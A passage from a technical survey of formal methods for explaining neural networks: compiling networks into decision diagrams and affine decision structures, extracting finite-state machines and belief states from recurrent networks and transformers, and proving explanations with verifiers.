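Whole-number weights change this. The remaining threshold is then also a whole number, so many different histories lead to exactly the same one. If T is the threshold, let

W = |T| + |w₁| + … + |wₙ|

The remaining threshold always lies between −W and W. With n levels and about 2W possible thresholds at each, the diagram has O(nW) nodes.

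A neuron with real-valued weights can benefit too if the modeller rounds them. Multiplying every weight by 100 and dropping the remaining decimals keeps two decimal places. Each additional decimal place makes W ten times larger and raises the limit on the diagram's size.

Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons that took all 256 pixels of an image as input and classified it as a handwritten 0 or 1. The neurons were about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% accurate with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory. Two digits were enough for accuracy, but the resulting diagram is exact only for the rounded neuron, which may disagree with the original when a sum is close to the threshold.

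### Joining the neurons

Connecting the neurons' decision diagrams the same way the neurons are connected gives a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes the network's output. This step is easy, but the circuit is no easier to analyze than the network. Deciding whether its output can ever be 1 is still NP-complete.

Questions about the circuit become easy to answer if it obeys two further rules. Decomposability requires the branches of an AND gate to share no variables, so a program can satisfy each branch separately. Determinism requires that no two branches of an OR gate are true for the same input, so a program can add up the branches' solution counts without counting any input twice.

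Under both rules, counting takes one pass through the circuit, multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates. In the three-input neuron, C = 0 leaves three of the four settings of A and B, and C = 1 leaves one:

1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 inputs out of 8

The same procedure works on a circuit with 256 inputs, where no program could list the cases.

Shi and colleagues use sentential decision diagrams, which obey both rules. These generalise ordinary decision diagrams by branching on formulas instead of single inputs, and for some functions they are exponentially smaller. The compiler works through the circuit from the inputs to the output, building a diagram for each gate from the diagrams for its inputs. Combining diagrams of sizes s and t with AND or OR takes time proportional to s × t. One step is fast, but the sizes can multiply over a long series of gates. Compilation is unlikely to be fast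 in every case, because that would give a fast method for NP-complete problems.

### A digit classifier with 5,900 nodes

For their main experiment, Shi and colleagues used the USPS collection of handwritten digits, reduced to black-and-white 16-by-16-pixel images. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish two digits at a time. The inputs and activations were 0 or 1, but the weights were real numbers, so these networks are binary in a looser sense than the one in the exclusive-or example.

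A network that separated 0s from 1s correctly classified 98.74% of the test images. The decision diagram compiled from it had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, and matched the network's output on all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible images.

The network's design helps explain this small size. Each neuron in the first layer takes a 3 by 3 square of pixels as input, and the outputs form a 7 by 7 grid. The second layer takes 2 by 2 squares from that grid and reduces it to 3 by 3, and a single output neuron takes those nine values. No neuron has more than nine inputs, so Shi and colleagues could compile each one without rounding. The decision also passes through just nine binary values, each of which depends on a 5 by 5 patch of pixels, a bottleneck that a fully connected network lacks.

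Shi and colleagues used the compiled form to compute the smallest set of pixels that guaranteed the network's answer for a given image. Such a set is called a sufficient reason. For one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough. The network answers "0" for every image in which these three pixels are white, whatever the other 253 are, so it gives this answer for at least one in eight of all possible images.

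Shi and colleagues used this strong guarantee to expose a weakness in the network. They kept the three pixels and filled in the others to draw a 1, and the network still answered "0". In the same way, they made a 0 that the network classified as a 1. They conclude that the network had learned which pixels separate the training images, but not what makes a digit a 0 or a 1.

The explanation is faithful, easy to state and valid for an enormous number of inputs, which is more than a trace achieves. It also gives a person good grounds to distrust the network. Darwiche, one of the paper's co-authors, later described how to summarise all such reasons at once in *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023). He calls the summary the complete reason for a decision, and computing it takes time proportional to the size of the decision diagram. If the three-input neuron receives A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, the complete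 reason for its output is that any two of these values hold.

### Questions about the whole function

Some questions are about the network's behavior across all inputs. Shi and colleagues used the compiled network to find that most pixels can push the answer in only one direction. They also found a block of pixels near the middle of the image that never affected the answer, because those pixels fed only one neuron in the second layer and the output neuron's circuit did not depend on that neuron.

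Robustness can also describe a whole network. For a single input x, it is the smallest number of input values that someone has to flip to change the answer:

r(x) = the smallest d(x, x′) for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the network's function and d is the number of positions where two inputs differ. The network's robustness is the average of r(x) over all possible inputs.

To compute the average robustness, the program starts with the set of all inputs that receive the answer 1. It keeps only those that stay in the set after any single flip, so the inputs it removes have a robustness of 1. It then repeats this step on the remaining inputs to find those with a robustness of 2, and so on. The program stores each set as a diagram, so it never has to list the inputs individually.

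The three-input neuron outputs 1 for four inputs. Of these, only A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 keeps its output no matter which single bit is flipped, so it has a robustness of 2 and the other three have 1. Among the four inputs with output 0, one also has a robustness of 2 and three have 1, so the average is (6 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 8 = 1.25.

Shi and colleagues applied this to two networks that distinguished 1s from 2s and differed only in their random starting weights.

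| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes after compilation | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The two networks have similar accuracy, but changing an answer of the first takes over three times as many pixel flips on average. This average overstates the practical difference because it covers all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, nearly all of which are random speckle. On the test images, the gap is less than two flips. The first network is still more robust, by an amount that can't be determined from the accuracy figures alone.

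A constraint solver can find the robustness for one input without compiling the network. Computing averages and counts is a harder class of problem that requires a compiled form or a program that counts solutions. Shi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between scalability and the range of possible analyses. A solver is better suited to answering one question about a large network, while compilation is useful for answering many questions about a small one.

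### How far later compilers reach

The next step was to compile networks whose weights are also −1 or +1. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, take advantage of the fact that such a neuron only counts. If m of the n inputs match their weights, the sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n. A neuron with threshold t therefore outputs +1 exactly when

m ≥ (n + t) / 2

which has the form "at least k of the n inputs match". The decision diagram for this condition needs at most k(n − k + 1) nodes. For two out of three that makes 4, as in the example above, and for 392 out of 784 it makes 154,056.

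Individual neurons are therefore cheap, and joining them is again the expensive part. Zhang and colleagues tested their compiler on networks that recognise all ten MNIST digits. They shrank the images for most of them and stopped any run after eight hours. The results for all possible inputs were:

| Pixels | Hidden neurons per layer | Test accuracy | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.23% | almost none | 288 |
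| 16 | 32 | 28.63% | 0.78 seconds | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 25.14% | 28 seconds | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.12% | 3 hours | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 49.16% | over 8 hours | none |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so none of the networks that compiled completely was useful for reading digits. The 36-pixel network has about 69 billion possible inputs. At a million forward passes per second, a program could test them all in 19 hours, so three hours of compilation is only a modest improvement.

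The compiler did far better when Zhang and colleagues restricted it to images close to a given one. One of their networks takes full 784-pixel images, has 180 hidden neurons and is 88.23% accurate. About 320 trillion images differ from a given one in at most six pixels. Trying them all at the same speed would take ten years, but the compiler took four minutes on average. For eight of the ten images tested, it showed that changing up to six pixels never leads to a wrong answer.

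A network with only 100 pixels but 100 neurons in its hidden layer ran out of memory for all ten images when six pixels could change, so the number of pixels was not the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues think the number of neurons per layer matters most.

Their compiler also gives exact counts, which can be used to check faster estimates. NPAQ, an approximate counting tool, was supposed to come within a factor of 1.8 of the true number of misclassified images at least 80% of the time. It did so in 89 of 115 cases, or 77%.

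A later paper, *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023), uses compiled networks to compute Shap scores, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. However, Meel and co-authors (2025) still describe existing methods for analysing binary networks as either limited in scale or prone to unsound results. They emphasise solvers and solution counters, which work on a logical formula representing the network.

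### Linear regions of ReLU networks

A network with real-valued inputs needs a different kind of diagram, because testing whether an input is 0 or 1 makes no sense. ReLU networks have a natural replacement, because for any fixed pattern of which neurons pass on their sums and which output zero, the network computes an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). These patterns divide the input space into regions with flat boundaries.

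Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, compile such networks into "typed affine decision structures". Each decision node tests a linear inequality, such as x ≥ y, and each path ends at an affine formula for the output. They build the structure by executing the network symbolically, with unknowns in place of numbers, and splitting the calculation in two at every ReLU neuron.

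They illustrate this with a continuous version of exclusive or. The network has to output about 0 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and about 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it accepts any values in between. Two hidden neurons are enough:

output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

Symbolic execution first tests whether x − y is at least 0. If it is, the first neuron outputs x − y. The second neuron's sum, y − x, is then zero or negative, so that neuron outputs zero and the network outputs x − y. If x − y is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the second outputs y − x, so the network outputs y − x. Two neurons could in principle have four on-off patterns, but one test and two formulas cover every input. The network therefore computes |x − y|, the distance between the inputs.

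Networks trained on the same task were less tidy. Schlüter and colleagues needed a much larger network, because substantially smaller ones failed to learn the function. They trained two with different settings and subtracted one compiled structure from the other, which gave an exact map of where the networks differ. The outputs were more than 0.3 apart in only eight regions, all near the centre of the square and far from the corners that define the task. They then converted each output to yes or no by checking whether it was at least 0.5. After this change, the networks agreed at the centre and disagreed mainly along the borders between the two answers.

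The subtraction finds every input for which the outputs differ, whereas comparing Petri net traces for a single input would show where inside the networks the difference arises.

The size of an affine structure depends on the number of regions, which depends on the number of inputs and can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Ten ReLU neurons in one layer can divide a plane into at most 56 regions, a six-dimensional space into 848, and a space of ten or more dimensions into 1,024. Each later layer can divide these regions again. Sharing reduces the size less than in a binary diagram, because two tests in a trained network almost never coincide.

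Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) encountered this growth with MNIST in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*. Direct compilation worked only for quite small networks, so they first reduced each image's 784 pixels to a few numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. They used networks with five layers of ten neurons and compiled their behaviour close to a single image. Going from two numbers per image to six increased the structure from 51 nodes to about 4,600 and the network's accuracy from 46% to 74%. Without the compression, a network of the same design reached 91%.

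Although small, the structure described every misclassified point near an image of a 9, including one that a person would find almost identical to the original but that the network classified as a 5. A solver would normally return only one such example. More recently, *AffineLens* (2026) searched for linear regions and drew them exactly for a network with two inputs, showing how the edges of the regions form the decision boundary.

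### What the compiled function leaves out

None of these compiled functions contains the network's hidden neurons. The three-node diagram for exclusive or doesn't show that a change in x₂ acted through Neuron 2, because a network that computes the same function without such a neuron would have the same diagram. Zhang and colleagues' compiler uses variables for the hidden activations while it joins the layers, but eliminates them before it finishes.

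An affine structure keeps some weights in an altered form. The tests for the first hidden layer contain that layer's weights, up to a common factor. The final formulas contain sums of products of weights from different layers, so the original weights can't be recovered from them. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight changes neither the function nor the compiled formula.

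Schlüter (2025), in *Towards Formal Explainability*, regards the loss of the internal representation as an advantage. A network's intermediate values are hard to understand because they spread information over many neurons, depend on the input in non-linear ways and do not correspond to human concepts. Compilation avoids the first two difficulties by replacing the neurons with explicit branches, but it helps less with the third. For an image classifier, a test in the compiled structure is still an inequality over hundreds of pixels and may be no easier to interpret than a hidden neuron.

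To preserve the hidden activations, a modeller can compile each neuron's output as a separate function of the network's inputs and keep a diagram for every neuron. The collection is step-by-step faithful at the level of activations, but it omits the sums that produce them. Shi and colleagues used a partial version of this method to trace the unused pixels to a neuron that did not affect the output. The final diagram alone would have shown only that the pixels had no effect.

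## Extracting a finite-state machine from hidden activations

A decision diagram needs a fixed list of inputs, but networks that process text or sensor readings take sequences of any length. Such a network may need only a little information about the past to produce its next output, in which case a finite-state machine could describe it however long the sequence gets. To find the machine, researchers record the network's hidden activations and treat groups of them as states.

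### Grouping hidden vectors

The simplest sequence model is a recurrent neural network, which reads one symbol at a time. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) of hidden activations and updates it at each step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the symbol, hₜ the hidden vector and yₜ the output. The hidden vector is a state, since it determines how the network will respond to any later input. But with a hundred real-valued activations, the network may never have the same vector twice, so nobody could list all its states.

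In a finite-state machine, each state has an output and one transition for each symbol, and one state is the start state. For example, a machine for running parity outputs, after each symbol, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. It needs two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

Extraction is a form of abstraction that merges hidden vectors into states. Merging two vectors preserves the network's input-output behavior if the network gives the same outputs from both, whatever symbols follow.

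*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the clustering method to work by Giles and colleagues in the early 1990s. The researcher runs the network on many sequences and groups hidden vectors that lie close together. Then, starting from a vector in each group, the researcher feeds the network each symbol and records which group the next vector falls in. One version, from 1996, forms the groups by dividing the range of every hidden activation into equal intervals. Using two intervals per activation divides the hidden space of a network with 50 hidden activations into 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. Other versions use a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means, which requires choosing the number of groups in advance.

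A small invented network shows how clustering can go wrong. It has one hidden number h, which starts at 0. A 0 leaves h unchanged, a 1 replaces it with 1 − 0.9h, and the network answers "odd" if h is at least 0.5. A run of 1s gives these values:

0, 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.181, 0.837, …

For up to ten 1s, h is below 0.35 after an even number and above 0.73 after an odd number. Clustering these values gives two separate groups, and the machine extracted from them computes parity correctly. But as the network reads more 1s, the values in both groups drift towards 0.526. After thirty 1s, h is 0.504 and the network wrongly answers "odd". It gives the same answer after every further 1. The extracted machine still computes parity correctly on these longer inputs, so it does not describe the network accurately.

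Clustering guarantees that the extracted machine is equivalent to the network if all the vectors in a group give the same output and, for each symbol, all move to the same group. This must hold for every vector the network can reach, including those outside the recorded sample. In the example, a 1 moves every value below 0.5 to the upper group. Values from 0.5 to 1 move to between 0.1 and 0.55, so a few stay in the upper group and the condition fails.

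There is also a theoretical reason to expect hidden vectors to form groups. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a language recognisable by a finite-state machine must organise its hidden vectors to match that machine. The proof does not apply to the drifting network, because that network's error grows until its answer changes.

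### Learning the machine from queries

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, builds a machine from a "teacher's" answers to two kinds of query, without looking at hidden vectors. In a membership query, the algorithm submits one sequence and the teacher classifies it. In an equivalence query, the algorithm proposes a whole machine, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a sequence on which it fails.

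For parity, L* first queries the empty sequence, 0 and 1. The answer for 1 differs from the answer for the empty sequence, so L* adds a second state. It then queries 10 and 11, whose answers match those of existing states. Every transition now has a destination, so L* proposes the two-state machine. If some finite-state machine is exactly equivalent to the network and the teacher always answers correctly, L* ends with the smallest such machine.

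A network can answer a membership query in a single run, but an equivalence query covers infinitely many sequences. Two finite machines can be compared by checking only sequences up to a fixed length, because if machines with m and n states differ, they differ on some sequence of at most m + n − 2 symbols. The drifting network behaves like a machine with 30 states, so the bound for comparing it with the two-state machine is 30 symbols, and the shortest sequence on which they disagree is exactly that long. For a trained network, n isn't known in advance, so the bound can't be calculated.

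Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, answered L*'s equivalence queries approximately. They built a second, rougher machine by dividing the space of hidden vectors into regions, and compared it with the one L* produced. When the two machines classified a sequence differently, the researchers ran the network on it. If L*'s machine was wrong, they gave the sequence to L* as a counterexample; otherwise, they split one of the rough machine's regions. Every counterexample is therefore a sequence on which the network and L*'s machine actually differ. However, the two machines can agree and both be wrong, and Weiss and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee equivalence.

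It worked well on networks that had learned simple languages. It found the right machine in under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark whose machines have at most five states. In 36 of 54 experiments with random languages, its final machine accepted exactly the language used for training. The 1996 method did not finish within 1,000 seconds on the same kind of network, and its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

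Even when extraction fails to produce a usable machine, it can reveal that a network has not learned what its test score suggests. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method then proposed a machine with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to guessing, and ran out of time. Another network had learned to check whether parentheses balance. No finite machine can do this for unlimited nesting, and each machine that L* proposed was right only up to some depth. Most counterexamples added one level of nesting, but one was an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. Random testing did not find either network's mistake.

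Both methods assume a small set of symbols, but many networks read real numbers. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label transitions with intervals instead of symbols. They build a tree from recorded runs, then merge states that have the same output and whose hidden vectors point in similar directions. On seven languages of decimal numbers, such as sequences without three negative numbers in a row, their machines had one to four states and matched the networks on every test.

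These languages depend only on whether each number is negative, so two intervals are enough. In other problems, the modeller has to find a suitable division, and no machine can be faithful if the division is too coarse. Slimi and colleagues also warn that merging widens what their machine accepts, so it may accept sequences that the network rejects. It may also reject valid sequences if there are too few recorded runs.

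### How a network acquires states during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, used extraction to watch a machine form. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on running parity, using every sequence of up to ten symbols. After each pass through the data, they extracted a machine, counting two hidden vectors as the same state if the distance between them was tiny (1% of the vectors' standard deviation).

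Before training, the machine extracted from the network had a few states with random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each sequence, which meant the network had in effect memorised the training set. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until every transition led back to an existing state. The error on longer sequences then fell at all lengths at once, and the network remained accurate on sequences of 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in its training.

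All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged came from sequences that require the same outputs whatever follows. This is not very surprising for parity, because any two sequences with the same correct answer have the same parity and so meet this condition. Merging two with different answers would have caused a training error. Why the vectors merged at all still needs explaining, because a network that had memorised the tree would already have had zero training error.

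van Rossem and Saxe explain it by the way gradient descent, the usual training method, changes two nearby vectors. If both should lead to the same outputs and one already does, moving the other towards it reduces the error. In a simplified model that lets each vector move freely, the squared distance between the two after training is

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B is zero only if the two sequences have the same correct output after every continuation in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of those continuations. If B is zero and A is negative, the formula gives d² = 0 and the vectors merge. If B is not zero, they stay apart.

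The experiments matched the model's prediction that merging needs enough data and small initial weights. Outside those conditions, the network still fitted every training sequence, but its states stayed in a tree instead of merging, and it did no better than guessing on sequences of 100 symbols. A network can therefore fit its training data perfectly without containing a finite-state machine.

The extracted machine had far more than two states because vectors for short sequences often failed to merge. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard procedure, combined the redundant states and left the two-state parity machine. The reduced machine is much easier to read, but the larger one is closer to what the network does internally.

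van Rossem and Saxe argue that a finite learned machine must be equivalent to the task's machine if the training set includes every sequence up to a length equal to the task machine's number of states. This depends on merges joining only sequences that the task treats alike. Without that condition, a large machine can agree with a small one on every short sequence and differ later, as the drifting network does. Their extraction also merges vectors that are close but not identical, so it does not prove that the network matches the machine forever. The test on 10,000 symbols makes a slow drift unlikely, though it could cover only a tiny share of the possible sequences.

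They found similar behaviour on random tasks with up to seven states. They also trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, on modular subtraction. Its hidden vectors did not clearly merge, but its attention patterns (which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones) did. The number of states also depended on the distance threshold. A much larger threshold gave a single state, and a much smaller one gave the maximum possible number.

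### States as probabilities

A transformer computes a vector for each position in the sequence, rather than updating one hidden vector from symbol to symbol. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and the running total is called the residual stream. Researchers have looked there for a different kind of state.

Their experiments use hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols often cannot tell which state the model is in, even knowing exactly how it works. The best the observer can do is give each state a probability. The list of these probabilities is the belief state, a term that implies nothing about whether a network has beliefs. If η is the current list and the next symbol is x, the new list is

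η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the new values, and dividing by this total makes them sum to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point has these beliefs about what comes next:

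| Symbols so far | The fixed 0 | The fixed 1 | The random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The next symbol is equally uncertain after the sequences 01 and 10. The symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a three in four chance of being 1 in the second. A model that stored only its prediction for the next symbol would lose this difference.

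In their main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs for this source form a fractal. They recovered the fractal with a linear regression from the network's 64-number vectors to the correct beliefs. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences. It became clearer as the transformer's training went on.

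They also tested whether the vectors hold more than the next-symbol prediction, using a source that emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. Distances between the network's vectors matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). For this source, the match with belief states appeared only when they combined the vectors from all layers.

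The source in the main experiment has three states, but an ideal predictor of it needs infinitely many, one for each point of the fractal, so a finite-state machine can only approximate that predictor. Grouping the points into three clusters would discard information that improves the predictions. Shai and colleagues showed that the vectors contain this information, but they did not test whether the network uses it to update its predictions.

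Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how the network arrives at these points. They found the expected fractal at the end of a transformer, and a second one in the middle that differed markedly from the correct beliefs. They could predict the middle one by adjusting the update equations to account for how attention works. The network therefore takes different steps from the ideal observer, even where the result is nearly the same, so a model made of belief updates would not be faithful to the network's individual steps.

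State explosion arises again when a network tracks beliefs about several independent processes. Five processes with three-part states have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint belief takes 242 numbers (the last follows from the others). Separate beliefs take only 5 × 2 = 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer trained on such data used about ten dimensions, with each process in its own part of the space, even when the network had room for all 242. When the processes were not quite independent, the network still began with separate beliefs, which made it somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later. Someone who could find the separate parts could study five small state spaces instead of one large one.

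### Why an untrained network is a necessary comparison

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a transformer's activations form a small state machine. X trained two-layer transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. All the transformers came within 0.02 nats (units of information) per symbol of the lowest possible prediction error. X then grouped the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a true state using labelled examples, and counted how often one cluster followed another in new sequences.

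These counts give an estimated transition law T̂, which X compared with the true law T. The error for state i is

Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ln(Tᵢⱼ / T̂ᵢⱼ)

and the score is the average over the four states, with 0 for a perfect match. X varied how much the symbols reveal about the state. For example, the first state emits its commonest symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one.

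| Source of the state labels | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters in the trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Clusters in an untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained network's clusters, shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, an untrained network with random weights did almost as well as the trained one, so clearly beating the shuffled labels is weak evidence that the method found something the network had learned. Even an untrained network's vectors depend on the symbols it receives, so positions with similar recent symbols have similar vectors. Because a recent symbol often reveals the state in this version, clustering the vectors sorts the positions roughly by state. The clusters then follow the true transition law because the data do. Training made a clear difference, of about 0.05, only in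 the medium version. In the hard version, the method recovered nothing.

A match with the true law therefore shows that a network has learned certain states only if the same procedure finds less in an untrained copy. The parity study includes this comparison, since van Rossem and Saxe extracted a machine at every stage of training. Regressions like those of Shai and colleagues need it too. X could recover the ideal beliefs well from trained activations, but about equally well from untrained ones, and at least as well from a list of the last four symbols. Shai and colleagues, who used a source with much more complicated beliefs, did find that their regression improved during training.

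X also replaced activations with ones from other sequences to test whether the clusters affect the output. In the easy version, the prediction changed by 0.009 on average when the replacement came from the same cluster, and by 0.236 when it came from a different one. The figures were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium version, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard one. So in the easy version the trained network's output depends on which cluster an activation is in, although much of the clustering existed before training.

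A proper state should also make earlier history irrelevant to predicting the next state. In the easy version, knowing the current cluster reduced the error in predicting the next one by 0.104 nats, and adding the previous cluster reduced it by a further 0.011. Four states are therefore a useful approximation, but they omit some history that helps predict the next cluster. X also made the task easier by giving the clustering program the correct number of states and using the true labels to name them.

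### State models of language models

X says these results do not support describing leading language models as state machines. One difficulty is that nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so an extracted machine cannot be compared with them.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) got round this by adding a hidden state to the text. While Google's Gemma 2 model generated the text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight fixed directions. The direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on this text alone and tested whether a linear regression could recover the ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction.

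The regression explained 49% of the variation in those beliefs. It explained 41% in a second network, trained on text that used the same eight directions but switched between them in any order. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising each direction's effect on the words, and only about eight points come from learning which state follows which. The two networks scored the same on text before the first change of direction, where knowing the transitions cannot help.

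The average activations for the eight states also formed a ring in the right order, but this too was partly misleading, because just after a change the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation. A targeted search still found a ring, which accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages. The true order fitted best out of 2,520 possible orders, and it did not stand out in the comparison networks.

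In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model long lists of random numbers drawn from a distribution with a given average and spread. After about a hundred numbers, the model's next-number predictions matched the distribution, and its activations lay on smooth curves, where similar averages corresponded to nearby points. When the average jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the predictions moved to the new average quickly. They also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

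Sarfati and colleagues then changed the activations directly. Moving them in a straight line from the point for 300 towards the point for 700 shifted the average of the predictions, but at 500 the predictions were much too spread out. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to the right value. This intervention is better evidence than a regression alone because it shows that the position on the curve affects the output. It also suggests that the states are continuous, so a finite machine would have to cut the curve at arbitrary points.

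Neither study produced a finite-state machine for a language model. Some researchers avoid the difficulty by training models to have discrete states, while others look for a different kind of formal model. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers into a programming language whose operations correspond to attention and the other parts of a layer. The translation is exact if a certain normalisation step is linear, but the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore remove the parts that have little effect on the output, and accept the shorter program if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

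This often gave short, readable programs, such as one that counts brackets, for networks that also worked on sequences longer than those in training. It did not succeed for networks that failed on longer sequences, which may have had no short description to find, as with the parity network that kept its tree.

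## Explanations proved by solvers without listing states

A solver can prove a statement about every input to a network without listing the inputs or replacing the network with a smaller model. It treats the network as a set of constraints and searches for values that would make the statement false. If none exist, the statement is true. For example, an explanation might state that two features determine the network's decision, whatever the values of the other features. A solver can either prove this or return an input that refutes it.

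### A network as a set of constraints

Each neuron contributes one constraint, which ties its output to its inputs. For the first hidden neuron of the exclusive-or network, the constraint is a₁ = Sign(−x₁ + x₂). To prove that the network answers −1 whenever its inputs are equal, an engineer adds two more constraints, x₁ = x₂ and "the prediction is +1", and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy all the constraints. No such values exist, which proves the claim.

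With real-valued inputs, a solver can't try the possibilities one by one, so it calculates bounds instead. Researchers call programs that do this for neural networks verifiers. The network that computes |x − y| shows how they work:

output = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), where x and y lie between 0 and 1

Intervals give the crudest bounds. Each neuron's sum lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1, and their total lies between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never both above zero, but interval bounds don't account for this.

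Straight lines give better bounds. For any s between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) is at most (s + 1)/2. Adding this up for both neurons gives

(x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1

Here x and y cancel out, which proves that the output never exceeds 1.

The output also never exceeds x + y, but the same lines can't prove it. At x = y = 0 they allow an output of 1, while x + y is 0. An approximate verifier, which relies on bounds alone, would return "unknown". An exact verifier splits the problem at one of the neurons. If x is at least y, the output is x − y, and otherwise it is y − x. Neither is more than x + y, so the claim holds in both cases. This method, called branch and bound, may need 2ʰ cases for h neurons. In practice, the bounds often show that a neuron's sum can't change sign, so the verifier doesn't have to split there.

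Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won. This verifier combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors.

### Reasons for a single decision

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) formally defines two kinds of explanation that a verifier can prove. Let f be the network, x the input and S a set of features. The input (x_S; z_rest) takes its values for S from x and all its other values from a second input z.

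- S is a sufficient reason if f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z.
- S is a contrastive reason if f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) for at least one z.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values are enough to fix the decision. A contrastive reason is a set of features that someone could change to get a different decision. A set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it do not form a contrastive reason. Every sufficient reason therefore shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason, since otherwise changing features outside the sufficient reason could alter the decision.

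The three-input neuron from the section on decision diagrams outputs 1 when at least two of the statements "A is 1", "B is 1" and "C is 0" are true. It outputs 1 for the input A = 1, B = 0, C = 0. The smallest sufficient reason is A and C together. Changing either A or C alone flips the output, so each is a contrastive reason.

The standard way to find a sufficient reason frees one feature at a time:

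1. Fix every feature at its value in x.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether any values of the free features can change the decision.
3. If they can't, leave the feature free. If they can, fix it again.
4. Go on to the next feature until each has had its turn.

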